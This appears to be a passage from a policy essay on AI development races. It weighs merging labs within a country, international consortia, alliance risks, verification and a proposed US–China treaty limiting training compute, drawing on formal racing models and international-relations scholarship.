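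In Gan's model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard (roughly the chance of catastrophe, when that is small) by at least 5.0 percentage points when there are two labs, or 8.3 when there are three. Competition to arrive first accounts for 4.5 of the 5.0 points. If a head start mattered about 1.7 times as much between two national projects as it does between companies, the two projects would race as hard as three companies and have the same 75% risk. That seems quite possible, because a company that comes second can still sell its products, while a government might fear for its survival.

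### Merging the labs inside each country

Much of the present race is between companies in the same country. Brundage thinks commercial competition is already leading developers to cut corners on safety. In late September 2026, five American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to safety controls and audits under a White House accord on superintelligence. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow them down.

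The leader's closest rival is now usually another American company, and a merger of the American labs would change that. In the two-team model, the safety level the leader can maintain is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams (D/e). If the closest American rival is 0.05 behind and enmity is 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.25. If the American labs merged and the closest rival became a Chinese lab that was 0.2 behind, with enmity of 0.5, the merged project could maintain 0.4. The race would become safer even though the remaining rival was more hostile. But if the merger raised Chinese enmity to 1, the safety level would fall to 0.2, lower than before the merger.

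If Beijing merged its own labs in response, China would also have fewer projects that could go wrong. But the merged Chinese project would probably be closer behind than any Chinese lab is now, so the consortium would lose some of the lead it had gained. The consortium would help most if Chinese companies kept competing with each other, which is unlikely if Beijing took it seriously.

### Allies and brokers

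A consortium like the one MacAskill proposes would resemble the Western alliance of 1956 more than the alliances of 1914, because the United States would have a majority stake and could restrain its partners. The main exception is chips, since American labs can't easily replace Taiwan's factories or Dutch chipmaking machines. A Chinese attack on Taiwan would therefore threaten the whole project. Members who believed that AGI favored attack would also feel that they had little time to decide, and Christensen and Snyder expect allies to drag one another into war under those conditions.

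Scholars disagree about how much weight to give this danger. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause the Outbreak of War?* (2011) argues that the theory's logic is flawed and that even the First World War doesn't fit it. But wars do often spread. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) found that 40% of wars with more than 1,000 casualties between 1823 and 2003 involved more than two countries.

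When there are many developers, each is more likely to leave expensive safety research to the others. A consortium could make its members share that cost, but they might still expect Washington to handle the difficult negotiations with Beijing.

Countries that belong to neither camp can help rivals reach agreements. Wayman gives the example of 1968, when France offered Paris as a meeting place for the United States and North Vietnam. Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, which both American and Chinese officials attended. It would have trouble playing that role again if it helped found a consortium that excluded China. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, expects American allies in Asia to have less room to hedge as the rivalry with China grows, so there may be fewer potential brokers even without a consortium.

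### Three possible races

The present situation is closest to two loose blocs. Pax Silica and WAICO exist, but private labs still compete within each country and some states deal with both sides.

| | Many labs in many states | Two loose blocs | Two unified projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to cut safety | High, because rivals are many and close, though losing is rarely a disaster for them | High, mostly from competition between companies in the same country | Lower if the leader is far ahead and its rival can accept losing; otherwise possibly the highest |
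| Risk of war | Probably the lowest, though governments could overlook a threat | Moderate, with some brokers left | Highest, with two obvious targets and few brokers |
| Ease of verification | Hardest, with many governments and sites | Two main governments, but many labs and foreign data centers | Fewest parties and sites, but the most closely guarded ones |

The best argument for two unified projects is that agreements between them would be easier to verify. If every pair of developers had to arrange inspections, five developers would need ten arrangements, while two would need only one. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies would enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, and this would also be easier to run with few members. But each project would be its government's most valuable military secret. Outsiders can learn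 more about private labs without any agreement, because the labs sell their models, publish some of their research and lose employees to each other.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by a council that would begin with only the United States and China, partly because an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit, and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Enforcing these rules would require finding chips, wherever they are and whoever owns them. Merging labs would make that easier, but the two governments could begin without a merger. They would also need other countries to join. Scher and colleagues think a deal between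 only the two countries would last perhaps a couple of years before another developer caught up.

A common rule could also do more for safety than a merger. In Gan's calculations, a shared limit on research at all three labs cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, while going from three labs to two cuts it only to 53%. Washington could impose such a limit on American companies without founding a project with its allies, which would give Beijing less reason to feel threatened. But Gan leaves out foreign rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, so the limit would have to cover China too. Beijing would probably be more willing to discuss such a limit before the two countries had built unified projects to defeat each other.
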